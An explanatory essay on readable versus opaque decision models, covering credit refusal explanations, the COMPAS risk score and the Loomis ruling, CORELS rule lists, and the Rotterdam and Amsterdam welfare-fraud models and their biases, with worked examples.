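> We refused your application because your automated score was too low. We used three facts about you: two missed payments, debts equal to 40% of your income, and two years in your current job. The missed payments lowered your score most, followed by your debts. Your time in the job raised it slightly. If you had missed no payments, we would have approved the loan. If you had missed one, we would still have refused it, unless your debts had also been no more than 20% of your income. If any of these facts is wrong or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

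The letter identifies the data, ranks them and states what would have changed the result, without giving any coefficients. This covers paragraphs 61 and 62 and most of what the Wiesbaden court wanted. The applicant still has to trust that the lender used only those three facts.

A US lender could send a much shorter notice, and it might give different reasons. Regulation B's commentary suggests comparing the applicant, feature by feature, with people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose those people have on average 6 years in the job, half a missed payment and debt at 50% of income:

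| Feature | Applicant's contribution to the score | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Years in job | +0.4 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Debt | −1.2 | −1.5 | +0.3 |

The notice would read, "Principal reasons for refusal: missed payments; length of employment." Debt is no longer among the reasons, because this applicant owes less than people who just passed. Time in the job, which counted in the applicant's favour in the European letter, is now a reason for refusal. Both accounts are correct. The letter compares the applicant with someone who has no missed payments, no debts and no time in the job, while the notice compares the applicant with people who narrowly got a loan. An applicant who received both would reasonably suspect a mistake unless the lender said which comparison each one used.

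## Predicting reoffending with a secret score or a short list of rules

US courts, prisons and probation services use a system called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, treats the calculation as a trade secret. A European credit agency that claims trade secrecy over a €10 phone contract must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, but Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a secret COMPAS score before sending a man to prison. Researchers have since found three short rules that predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

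### The score in Eric Loomis's file

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how Loomis was sentenced. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, shown as bars on a scale of 1 to 10, all of them high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

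Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the score without knowing how the company weighted each factor. The court answered that he could check the information used to calculate it. His report listed 21 questions and their answers, which recorded 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could dispute any answer, but he couldn't find out how much it had counted toward the score.

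Because the COMPAS method was secret, the parties also disagreed about how it treated men. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each man with other men. The court never established which was true. It held that taking gender into account made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

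In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn the judge that the company keeps the calculation secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not individuals, and that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population. They must also mention studies suggesting that it may overestimate the risk that minority offenders pose. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

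The restrictions assume that a judge who has read the warnings can decide how much weight the score deserves. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the law professor Brandon Garrett's objection that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. However, disclosure might not have helped Loomis, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

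### What ProPublica found in Florida

Two months before the Loomis ruling, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) tested COMPAS from the outside in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. They took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest.

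| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a medium or high score among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share with a low score among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share with a new arrest among those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The journalists concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The company equivant rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica* and defended the score's "predictive parity", the similarity in the third row. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed the journalists' statistics in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

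All the percentages in the table can be right at once. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. When arrest rates differ between two groups, a score whose flags are equally reliable in both will usually flag more people wrongly in the group with more arrests. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about which kind of error makes a score unfair, and publishing the formula would not have settled that.

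### How a tree picks its questions

The simplest readable alternatives to COMPAS sort people with yes-or-no questions, as a decision tree does. Take an invented group of 100 people, 40 of whom reoffend. To choose the first question, a common learning algorithm measures how mixed a group is, using a quantity called Gini impurity:

Gini impurity = 1 − (share who reoffend)² − (share who do not)²

For the whole group this is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. A group in which everyone has the same outcome has an impurity of 0, and an even mix has 0.5. The algorithm tries out every available question and calculates the average impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size. Here are two candidates:

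| Possible first question | Yes | No | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three prior convictions? | 30 people, 21 reoffend | 70 people, 19 reoffend | 0.403 |
| Under 23? | 33 people, 22 reoffend | 67 people, 18 reoffend | 0.410 |

In the first row, the group of 30 has an impurity of 0.42 and the group of 70 has about 0.396, so the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.396 = 0.403. That is the lower of the two results, so the tree starts with convictions. The algorithm then repeats the procedure within each group. Suppose that 15 of the 70 people with at most three convictions are under 23, and that 10 of those 15 reoffend, compared with 9 of the other 55. Splitting this group by age gives a tree with three end points, called leaves:

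- More than three convictions: 21 of 30 reoffend, so the tree predicts reoffending.
- At most three convictions and under 23: 10 of 15 reoffend, so it predicts reoffending.
- At most three convictions and 23 or over: 9 of 55 reoffend, so it predicts no reoffending.

For a 20-year-old with one conviction, the answer to the tree's first question is no and the answer to the second is yes, so the path ends in the second leaf. The path shows that this person's age led to the prediction, and the counts show that the prediction is wrong for a third of the people in that leaf.

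Lipton noticed that a tree too large to read as a whole can still sort one person quickly. A tree with a depth of five, meaning at most five questions per person, can have from six to 32 leaves. A defendant can easily follow one path through a tree of either size, but a lawyer who wants to know whether the tree treats similar people differently has to compare the leaves. With 32 leaves, each would also hold only about three of the 100 people, so most of the predictions would depend largely on chance.

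Small changes in the data can produce a different tree. Suppose a clerk discovers that one of the reoffenders, a 20-year-old, had three convictions, not four. The convictions question now produces a group of 29 people, of whom 20 reoffended, and a group of 71, of whom 20 reoffended. Its weighted impurity rises to 0.411, so age, at 0.410, becomes the better first question. The new tree predicts reoffending for everyone under 23 and uses convictions only for older people. In this example everyone still gets the same prediction, but the reason for a 20-year-old with five convictions is now their age instead of their record. With more features, the predictions can change as well.

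### Three rules from the same data

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed a method called CORELS and applied it to ProPublica's data. It produces a rule list, a lopsided tree in which the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
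3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

Most tree algorithms choose one question at a time and never revise earlier choices, so they can miss a better combination. CORELS compares whole lists, giving each a penalty equal to the share of people it gets wrong in the training data plus 0.005 for every rule. An extra rule is worth including only if it raises accuracy on that data by at least half a percentage point.

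The researchers gave CORELS 122 possible conditions. These can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and about 25 billion of five, so the method has to rule out most lists without examining them. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules didn't cover, so they can't correct the earlier rules' mistakes. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of people wrong, a penalty of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. If another list's first two rules get 34% of people wrong, its penalty is at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so CORELS can discard every list that starts with those two rules.

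It also discards rules that cover too few people to justify their penalty. When the same rules in a different order cover the same people, it keeps only the most accurate order. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, the best list it has found is provably the best possible. This proof holds only for the training data, the 122 conditions and the chosen penalty per rule. The list may not do best on new defendants, and other facts about them might predict better.

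To test the method on new cases, the researchers divided the data into ten parts and repeatedly trained on nine and tested on the tenth. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between the ten tests. None of eight other methods, including random forests, which combine many trees, was more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

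Matching COMPAS's accuracy does not make a model very accurate. In ProPublica's data, predicting that nobody would have a new arrest would have been right 55% of the time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a data-processing error had inflated the share of people with a new arrest by over 24%. The corrected share is about 36%, so the same prediction would be right about 64% of the time. The error had little effect on COMPAS's overall accuracy, so its yes-or-no predictions are barely more accurate than predicting no new arrests. The scores still contain some information, because ProPublica found that people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to have a new arrest as people with low ones.

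The rule list doesn't mention race, and CORELS left race out even when the researchers made it available. Yet the list wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, much as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues note that the black defendants in these data were younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6. Someone who has only the three rules can't see this disparity, because finding it requires the records of the people to whom the rules apply.

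The list also depends on which tenth of the data the researchers left out of training. It represents the result in seven of the ten training runs. In the other three, CORELS added a rule, so the model also predicts a new arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The printed versions differ too. The paper's introduction gives the age range in the second rule as 21 to 23, and a later article by Rudin and colleagues gives the age range in the first rule as 19 to 20. With a published list, a lawyer can at least notice such differences and ask which version the court used.

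### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop CORELS, generalized from results like these. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that important decisions about people should rest on models that people can read directly, rather than on opaque models with explanations added afterwards.

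Rudin held that readable models usually predict about as well as others when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, although many developers assume that they must predict less well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

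Post-hoc explanations, by contrast, can't match the original model in every case, since a perfect match could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis, in which journalists fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age and record. That describes a pattern in the scores, but COMPAS may not use race at all. If the regression captures the effect of age too crudely, for example, some of that effect can show up in the coefficient for race. This criticism doesn't affect the error rates in the table above, which the journalists counted directly.

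Rudin also argued that a secret score is hard to combine with other information a judge has. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and judges who don't know this can't tell whether they need to allow for it themselves. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one mistake, while a form with three has a 3% chance. However, Angelino and colleagues report that officials in serious criminal cases have miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors. A lawsuit followed, and such mistakes are easier to prove because the score is published.

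Rudin proposed that, for certain important decisions, nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin conceded that readable models take more work and expertise to build, and that an overly broad ban could drive companies away from useful projects.

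Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would probably count as readable if the company published it. In that respect, it is an odd example for this argument. People outside the company can't benefit from a readable model's simplicity if the model is kept secret.

### What the makers of COMPAS say

In 2018 a study in *Science Advances* reported that a model with two features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which it said used 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* calls that number seriously misleading. According to the company, the risk score has only six inputs, and most of the other questions are used to identify needs such as treatment. The company also argues that the similar accuracy of other methods confirms that COMPAS works.

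If the company is right about the inputs, Rudin's point about typing errors is much weaker, since six entries would have only a 6% chance of containing a mistake. But an input can be calculated from several answers. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 of the 137 questions behind the score for violent crime alone, which would raise the chance to about 23%. The point about equal accuracy is a fair defence of the score's validity, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret calculation to a public one.

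The company had published part of the calculation in its guide for practitioners. The equation for the violence score added up five factors, including age and history of violence, each multiplied by a weight, but the guide showed every weight only as the letter "w". Rudin and colleagues took the equation literally, found that it didn't fit the Florida scores, and suspected an error. Two of the company's employees, Jackson and Mendoza, replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners and left out how the model transforms its inputs. If specialists could misread the equation, a defence lawyer was unlikely to read it correctly.

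Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using the score has full access to its variables and logic. Defendants don't have that access, and it evidently did not help the court in Loomis, which could not establish how COMPAS used gender. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2020 that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

### How accurate are readable models now?

Recent comparisons support part of Rudin's claim about accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. On the 79 that involved sorting cases into two classes, as in predicting a new arrest, most methods had similar accuracy, though additive models with curves built from small trees did slightly better. On the 137 that involved predicting a quantity, the differences were much larger, and plain linear models did comparatively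 badly. The study included no opaque models, but it cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Since then, tabular foundation models, a new kind of opaque model, have outperformed boosted trees in several comparisons. These are large neural networks already trained on many tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such model, TabPFN, scored 0.854 on average across 49 classification data sets, compared with 0.828 for boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical gain over boosted trees of 2 to 4 percentage points. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a newer version, TabPFN-3, beat the strongest boosted trees on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults.

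These studies compare opaque models with each other, but boosted trees generally predict at least as well as readable models, so the gap between a readable model and the best available one is now probably a few points on many tasks. That difference would matter to a lender with millions of customers. Researchers have started to look inside these networks, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports some recognisable structure in the calculations, but nobody could use it to explain an individual decision in court.

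The evidence doesn't show that courts need such a model. Very different methods have predicted new arrests with similar accuracy, which suggests that the records contain little more information that a better method could use. The newer results are averages over many subjects or concern credit, so they don't show a gain for this task. Rudin's weaker proposal suits this situation well, because a court that knew the difference in accuracy could decide whether a few extra correct predictions were worth losing the ability to check them.

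Because so many models are similarly accurate, it is also hard to justify choosing one readable model over another. If ten models predict equally well, one of them is likely to be readable, which supports Rudin's argument. But the models don't all flag the same people, and the readable ones use different rules. The 24-year-old with two prior offences could fairly ask why the court chose a list that counts his age against him when an equally accurate one would not. CORELS can prove that a list is the best for one set of records, but another set may produce the other list.

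### Arrests are not offences

A tree that predicts "reoffending" has usually learned from data on something else, such as arrests. ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations, which followed the definition in the company's own guide. This measure misses someone who commits a burglary and is never arrested for it, and it counts an innocent person arrested by mistake as a reoffender.

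Suppose 40 of 100 people in each of two districts commit another offence. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 30 of the 40, but they arrest only 20 of the 40 in the second. A model trained on arrest records will rate people in the first district as 50% more likely to "reoffend", although they behave no differently. Leaving the district out of the features doesn't solve this, because people there will also have more prior arrests. A rule about prior offences will therefore still reflect the difference in policing, even though it looks reasonable to anyone reading it.

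Counting convictions instead of arrests would remove some mistaken arrests. Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions are a better measure for risk scores but did not have complete records of them. Convictions still leave out offenders the police didn't catch. The records also contain ordinary errors. ProPublica matched people's scores to their criminal records by name and date of birth, and found that 3.75% of the matches in a random sample of 400 cases were wrong.

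The wording of a prediction can make this problem easier or harder to see. Angelino and colleagues printed the list with "predict yes", meaning that the person will reoffend. Rudin's version has "predict arrest", which is what the model learned to do. A judge who reads "arrest" has at least some reason to ask how the police decide whom to arrest.

### What a defendant, a lawyer and a judge could do with the list

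The rule list is useful to a defendant for finding errors, but not for much else. It uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so a defendant could check it in under a minute. Loomis's report listed 12 earlier arrests, so if arrests count as prior offences, the third rule would have flagged him too. He would have known exactly why, and that correcting one or two entries would not change the prediction. He also could not have done anything to get a better result next time, since nobody can lower their age or erase a correct record.

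A defence lawyer could do more with a short list of rules than with a secret score, as two cases from Angwin and colleagues illustrate. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to an 18-year-old black woman who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter and had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record. It gave a 3 to a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools and had a record of two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery. The woman had no new charges in the next two years, while the man later committed grand theft.

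The rule list would have made the same mistake about the man, because he had only three prior offences and the third rule requires more than three. It would flag the woman only if juvenile misdemeanours count as prior offences, which would give her four. Her lawyer could see this at once and argue about whether they should count. The lawyer could also object that the list flags every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, but not a woman in the same position. In Loomis the lawyers couldn't establish whether COMPAS treated men and women differently in this way.

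A judge could see that the list uses only three facts and leaves out everything else, including the seriousness of the crime and drug treatment. But the list predicts only yes or no, so a person with four prior offences gets the same prediction as one with forty. Another readable model that Rudin presents, a scorecard, would suit a judge better. It adds a point for each of four facts, such as being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. It also converts the total into a risk, which SCHUFA's public table does not do. The risk of a new arrest within three years ranges from 11.9% for a total of −1 to 95.3% for a total of 4.

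These uses are plausible, but Angelino and colleagues and Rudin measured how well the models predict, not how people in court use them. The closest evidence comes from lay people. Rudin expects a judge with an open model to notice what it leaves out, and the apartment experiments challenge that expectation most directly. A plain warning helped those participants more than seeing the formula did, so a judge might benefit most from the rule list with a sentence saying that it doesn't account for how serious the crime was.

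## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each trained a model on past welfare investigations to help decide whom to investigate next. Rotterdam's model had 500 decision trees, which nobody can read as a whole. Amsterdam chose a model with only 15 features and a readable curve for each. Both cities let journalists examine their models, and both have stopped using them.

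From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated many of those with the highest scores. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, flagged new applications that seemed to need a closer look. Investigators in both cities could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. In Rotterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and some people lost their benefits over small errors.

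### The model Rotterdam handed over

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED spent nearly two years getting access to the model. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the trained model, along with the source code, a list of the features and the city's own evaluations. Rotterdam refused to share the training data, but it sent charts of each feature in a web file whose code contained the training records of 12,707 people, without names. The city later confirmed that it had released the records by mistake.

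Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 boosted trees, each with up to nine questions. It used 315 features, including age, gender, neighbourhood and about 20 measures of language. WIRED's article *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), republished by the Pulitzer Center, counts 54 features based on caseworkers' subjective judgements. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city typically investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores.

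The model learned from people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so it was an imperfect measure of fraud, just as arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending. Rotterdam itself says that many violations involve the duty to report small changes at home immediately, which many recipients do not understand.

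### Boosting in two rounds

An example with four invented groups of welfare recipients, all the same size, shows how each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Investigators found violations by 50% of the people overall, so the model starts by predicting a 50% chance of a violation for everyone.

| Group | Violations found | Start | After tree 1 | Error left | After tree 2 | Error left |
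|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, with roommates | 80% | 50% | 70% | +10 | 85% | −5 |
| Under 30, no roommates | 60% | 50% | 70% | −10 | 55% | +5 |
| 30 or over, with roommates | 50% | 50% | 30% | +20 | 45% | +5 |
| 30 or over, no roommates | 10% | 50% | 30% | −20 | 15% | −5 |

The first tree's question is chosen in much the same way as the reoffending tree's. Age separates people best. Those under 30 average 70% and everyone else averages 30%, so the tree adds 20 points for the younger group and subtracts 20 for the older one. The second tree is trained to predict the remaining errors. Age no longer helps, but people with roommates average 15 points above their predictions and people without average 15 below, so the tree corrects for that.

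Every prediction is now wrong by five points. A third tree can remove these errors if it uses both age and roommates, because it can then correct each group separately. With that tree added, having roommates adds 20 points for someone under 30 but 40 points for someone older, so no single number describes how much roommates count.

Developers usually apply only a small part of each tree's correction, say a tenth, so the first tree would move younger people from 50% to 52%. This makes the model less likely to fit quirks in the data, and it is one reason boosted models need so many trees. Models that predict a yes or no also generally add up log-odds, as the loan formula does, and then convert the total to a probability.

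### Why visible splits do not make a readable model

Rotterdam's model can contain up to 4,500 questions, nine in each of 500 trees. Anyone can look at them through a public interface described in *rotterdam risk scores*. The interface presents all 315 inputs as a form, runs the actual model and shows the person's path through every tree. In one tree, the path starts with someone who had a first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days and has fewer than 4.5 appointment reports of a certain kind, and it ends with a value of 0.0066.

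That path is easy to follow. But 0.0066 means very little until someone adds the values from the other 499 trees, which may test the same features with different cut-offs and after different conditions. The interface can also print the conditions that one person met as text. An example on the project's page lists well over a hundred, on features ranging from age to the number of outgoing emails, and ends with a score of 0.6661. It doesn't show how much any condition contributed, or even whether that condition raised or lowered the score. The printout shows how opaque the model was, which is what the person who built the interface intended.

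The same feature can also raise one person's risk score and lower another's. In WIRED's simplified example, a decision tree first splits people by gender, then uses information about children and relationships for women, and about language skills and finances for men. Being male could therefore raise or lower a person's score.

The model also fails Lipton's test of decomposability, because some inputs make no sense even on their own. Half the people in the data have the code "0" for their spoken language, and the city doesn't know what that code means. Caseworkers could write comments about a person, but the system recorded only whether the field was empty. The comment "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their comments.

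### Changing one fact and comparing scores

The journalists studied the model by changing inputs and comparing the scores, much as someone with black-box access would, rather than trying to read its trees. To test gender, for example, they made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both copies. Any difference between a person's two scores came from gender alone. They also compared the scores of the real men and women in the data, who differed in other ways too.

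| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score nearly 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group | More than 1.5 times as likely |

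Most of the gap for parents therefore came from other features that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships. By contrast, other differences between men and women partly hid the effect of gender. A list of features, even one ranked by importance, would not have shown either pattern.

The journalists had to change related features together, because some combinations are impossible, such as having two children without being a parent. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such dependencies in the city's code and data. When the journalists changed all the measures of Dutch language skills at once, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to have a high-risk score as people with good Dutch. Ethnic origin was not among the features, but Dutch authorities regard language as a possible proxy for it.

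To show how these effects add up, WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed him step by step into two invented people. Sara is a single mother with money problems, and Yusef is an Arabic-speaking migrant from Iraq. A higher place on the list means a higher risk score, and people above place 27,000 were at risk of investigation.

| Change | Places gained | New place out of 30,000 |
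|---|---|---|
| Typical man | – | 16,815 |
| **Sara:** female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| **Yusef:** speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| Lives with roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Caseworker doubts he will find a job | 3,290 | 28,746 |

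This is much easier to understand than 4,500 questions, but the individual steps need to be interpreted carefully. In a model like this, the effect of a change can depend on which changes came before it, so a different order could give Sara's gender a different number of places. Ranking also makes small differences in score look large, because many recipients have similar scores. The journalists had to simulate the list from the average and spread of the city's scores.

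### What the tests left open

The journalists could show whom the model rated as risky, but not whether those ratings were wrong. They would have needed to know who had broken the rules, which Rotterdam withheld on privacy grounds. Women might have had higher scores because they committed more violations, because investigators had looked at them more often, or because of how the city selected people for its training data. Some of the profiles the journalists constructed may also have combined characteristics that rarely occur together in real life.

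The training data give strong reason to doubt the model's use of age, the feature that influenced scores most. Being young raised a person's score, but only 52 people in the data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Access to the training data, rather than to the model's decision trees, revealed this shortage.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. About 21% of randomly checked recipients had broken some rule, so if the figure refers to the share of correct flags, about 32 in 100 flagged people had broken a rule and 68 had not. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, looking at a different performance measure, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but it would still be hard to justify a search as intrusive as going through someone's laundry when the model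 is wrong this often.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before the investigation, after external auditors criticised it and the city's own tests found bias. The auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to another WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. Rotterdam had therefore hidden the model's use from the people it investigated, though it was very open about the model with journalists in 2022 and 2023.

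In March 2023 Rotterdam told the journalists that it was redesigning the system to be easy to explain, but declined to share details. That September, the City of Rotterdam (2023) said in written answers that it was not working on a new version and had not done so before. Two months later, an advisory committee brought together by the organisation Algorithm Audit considered models that choose welfare recipients for re-examination. In its advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the committee judged training methods such as boosted trees too complex to explain adequately.

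### How Amsterdam's curves work

Amsterdam used an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model developed by Microsoft Research. Like Rotterdam's model, it is built by boosting, but each tree can use only one feature. The learning algorithm fits a small tree using the first feature, fits another to the remaining errors using the second, and continues through all the features. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times, making a tiny correction each time.

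Because each tree uses only one feature, the algorithm can add up all the trees for a feature and draw the total as a single stepped curve. It also repeats the fitting on random samples of the data and averages the curves, which smooths out some chance patterns in the data. The result resembles SCHUFA's table of points, except that the algorithm sets the steps.

Because such a model has one curve per feature, it could keep the first two trees in the boosting example above but not the third. Age would always count for 20 points in either direction and roommates for 15, so the model would stay five points off for every group. Developers can reduce the error by allowing a few joint terms for pairs of features, which people read from a coloured grid instead of a curve. The loss of accuracy is often small. On a standard set of income data, Microsoft Research reports 0.928 for this method, 0.927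 for boosted trees and 0.907 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Smart Check's 15 features included whether someone had applied for or received benefits before, the total of their assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications with a score above 0.56. The contributions in this example are invented:

| Part of the score | Applicant | Contribution in log-odds |
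|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −0.1 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.3 |
| Received benefits before | Yes | +0.2 |
| Assets | €4,000 | −0.1 |
| Other 12 features together | | 0.0 |
| **Total** | | **+0.3** |

A total of +0.3 gives a probability of 0.57, just over the threshold. If the applicant had one address on file instead of three, and that contributed −0.1 instead of +0.3, the total would be −0.1 and the probability 0.48, so the model would not flag the application. The model calculates the probability directly from these contributions, so an official can see at once, without a post-hoc estimate, that the three addresses made the difference. The official can then check whether there is an innocent reason for them.

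### What specialists see in such curves

The best-known argument for reading models this way is the pneumonia case that Lipton described, in which patients with asthma seemed to be at lower risk because they had received more intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) traces the case to a 1990s project meant to help hospitals decide which patients to treat at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a readable model trained on the same data contained the asthma rule. The team rejected the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to pneumonia records, and the asthma pattern appeared again, but an expert could remove or redraw that part of the model.

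Even data scientists don't always read such curves critically. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists explore a model using either an additive model's curves or SHAP charts, then surveyed 197 more. They had planted common faults in the data, such as badly handled missing values. The data scientists trusted the displays too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed. Lay people could answer simple questions about such curves in the small study mentioned earlier, but neither result suggests that a city can publish its curves and expect readers to find the faults in them.

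### The bias that no curve could show

Amsterdam worried mainly about discrimination, and the curves were of limited use for detecting it. The city had left gender, nationality and age out of the model, but other features might act as proxies for them. A curve can show that having more addresses on file raises a person's score, but not whether migrants have more of them. As with the rule list for new arrests, checking whether the model wrongly flagged one group more often required people's records.

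The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
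|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share it flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, which is the same conflict between measures as in the dispute over COMPAS. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western nationality.

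The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article that the Pulitzer Center republished, reports that the caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

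To correct the bias against migrants, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 50 needed investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 did. The learning algorithm can then lower its errors by using anything that hints at nationality. The developers can remove this incentive by making some people count for more than one person and others for less:

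| Nationality | Outcome | People | Weight per person | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Needed investigation | 50 | 1.10 | 55 |
| Western | Did not | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Non-Western | Needed investigation | 60 | 0.92 | 55 |
| Non-Western | Did not | 40 | 1.125 | 45 |

After weighting, 55% of each group needed investigation, so nationality alone no longer helped the algorithm predict who needed it. These numbers are invented, but the city changed the weights in the same directions.

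The correction worked on the old applications. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction also substantially increased the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, as well as an existing bias against full-time parents, which the city had not tested for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this would be hard to detect.

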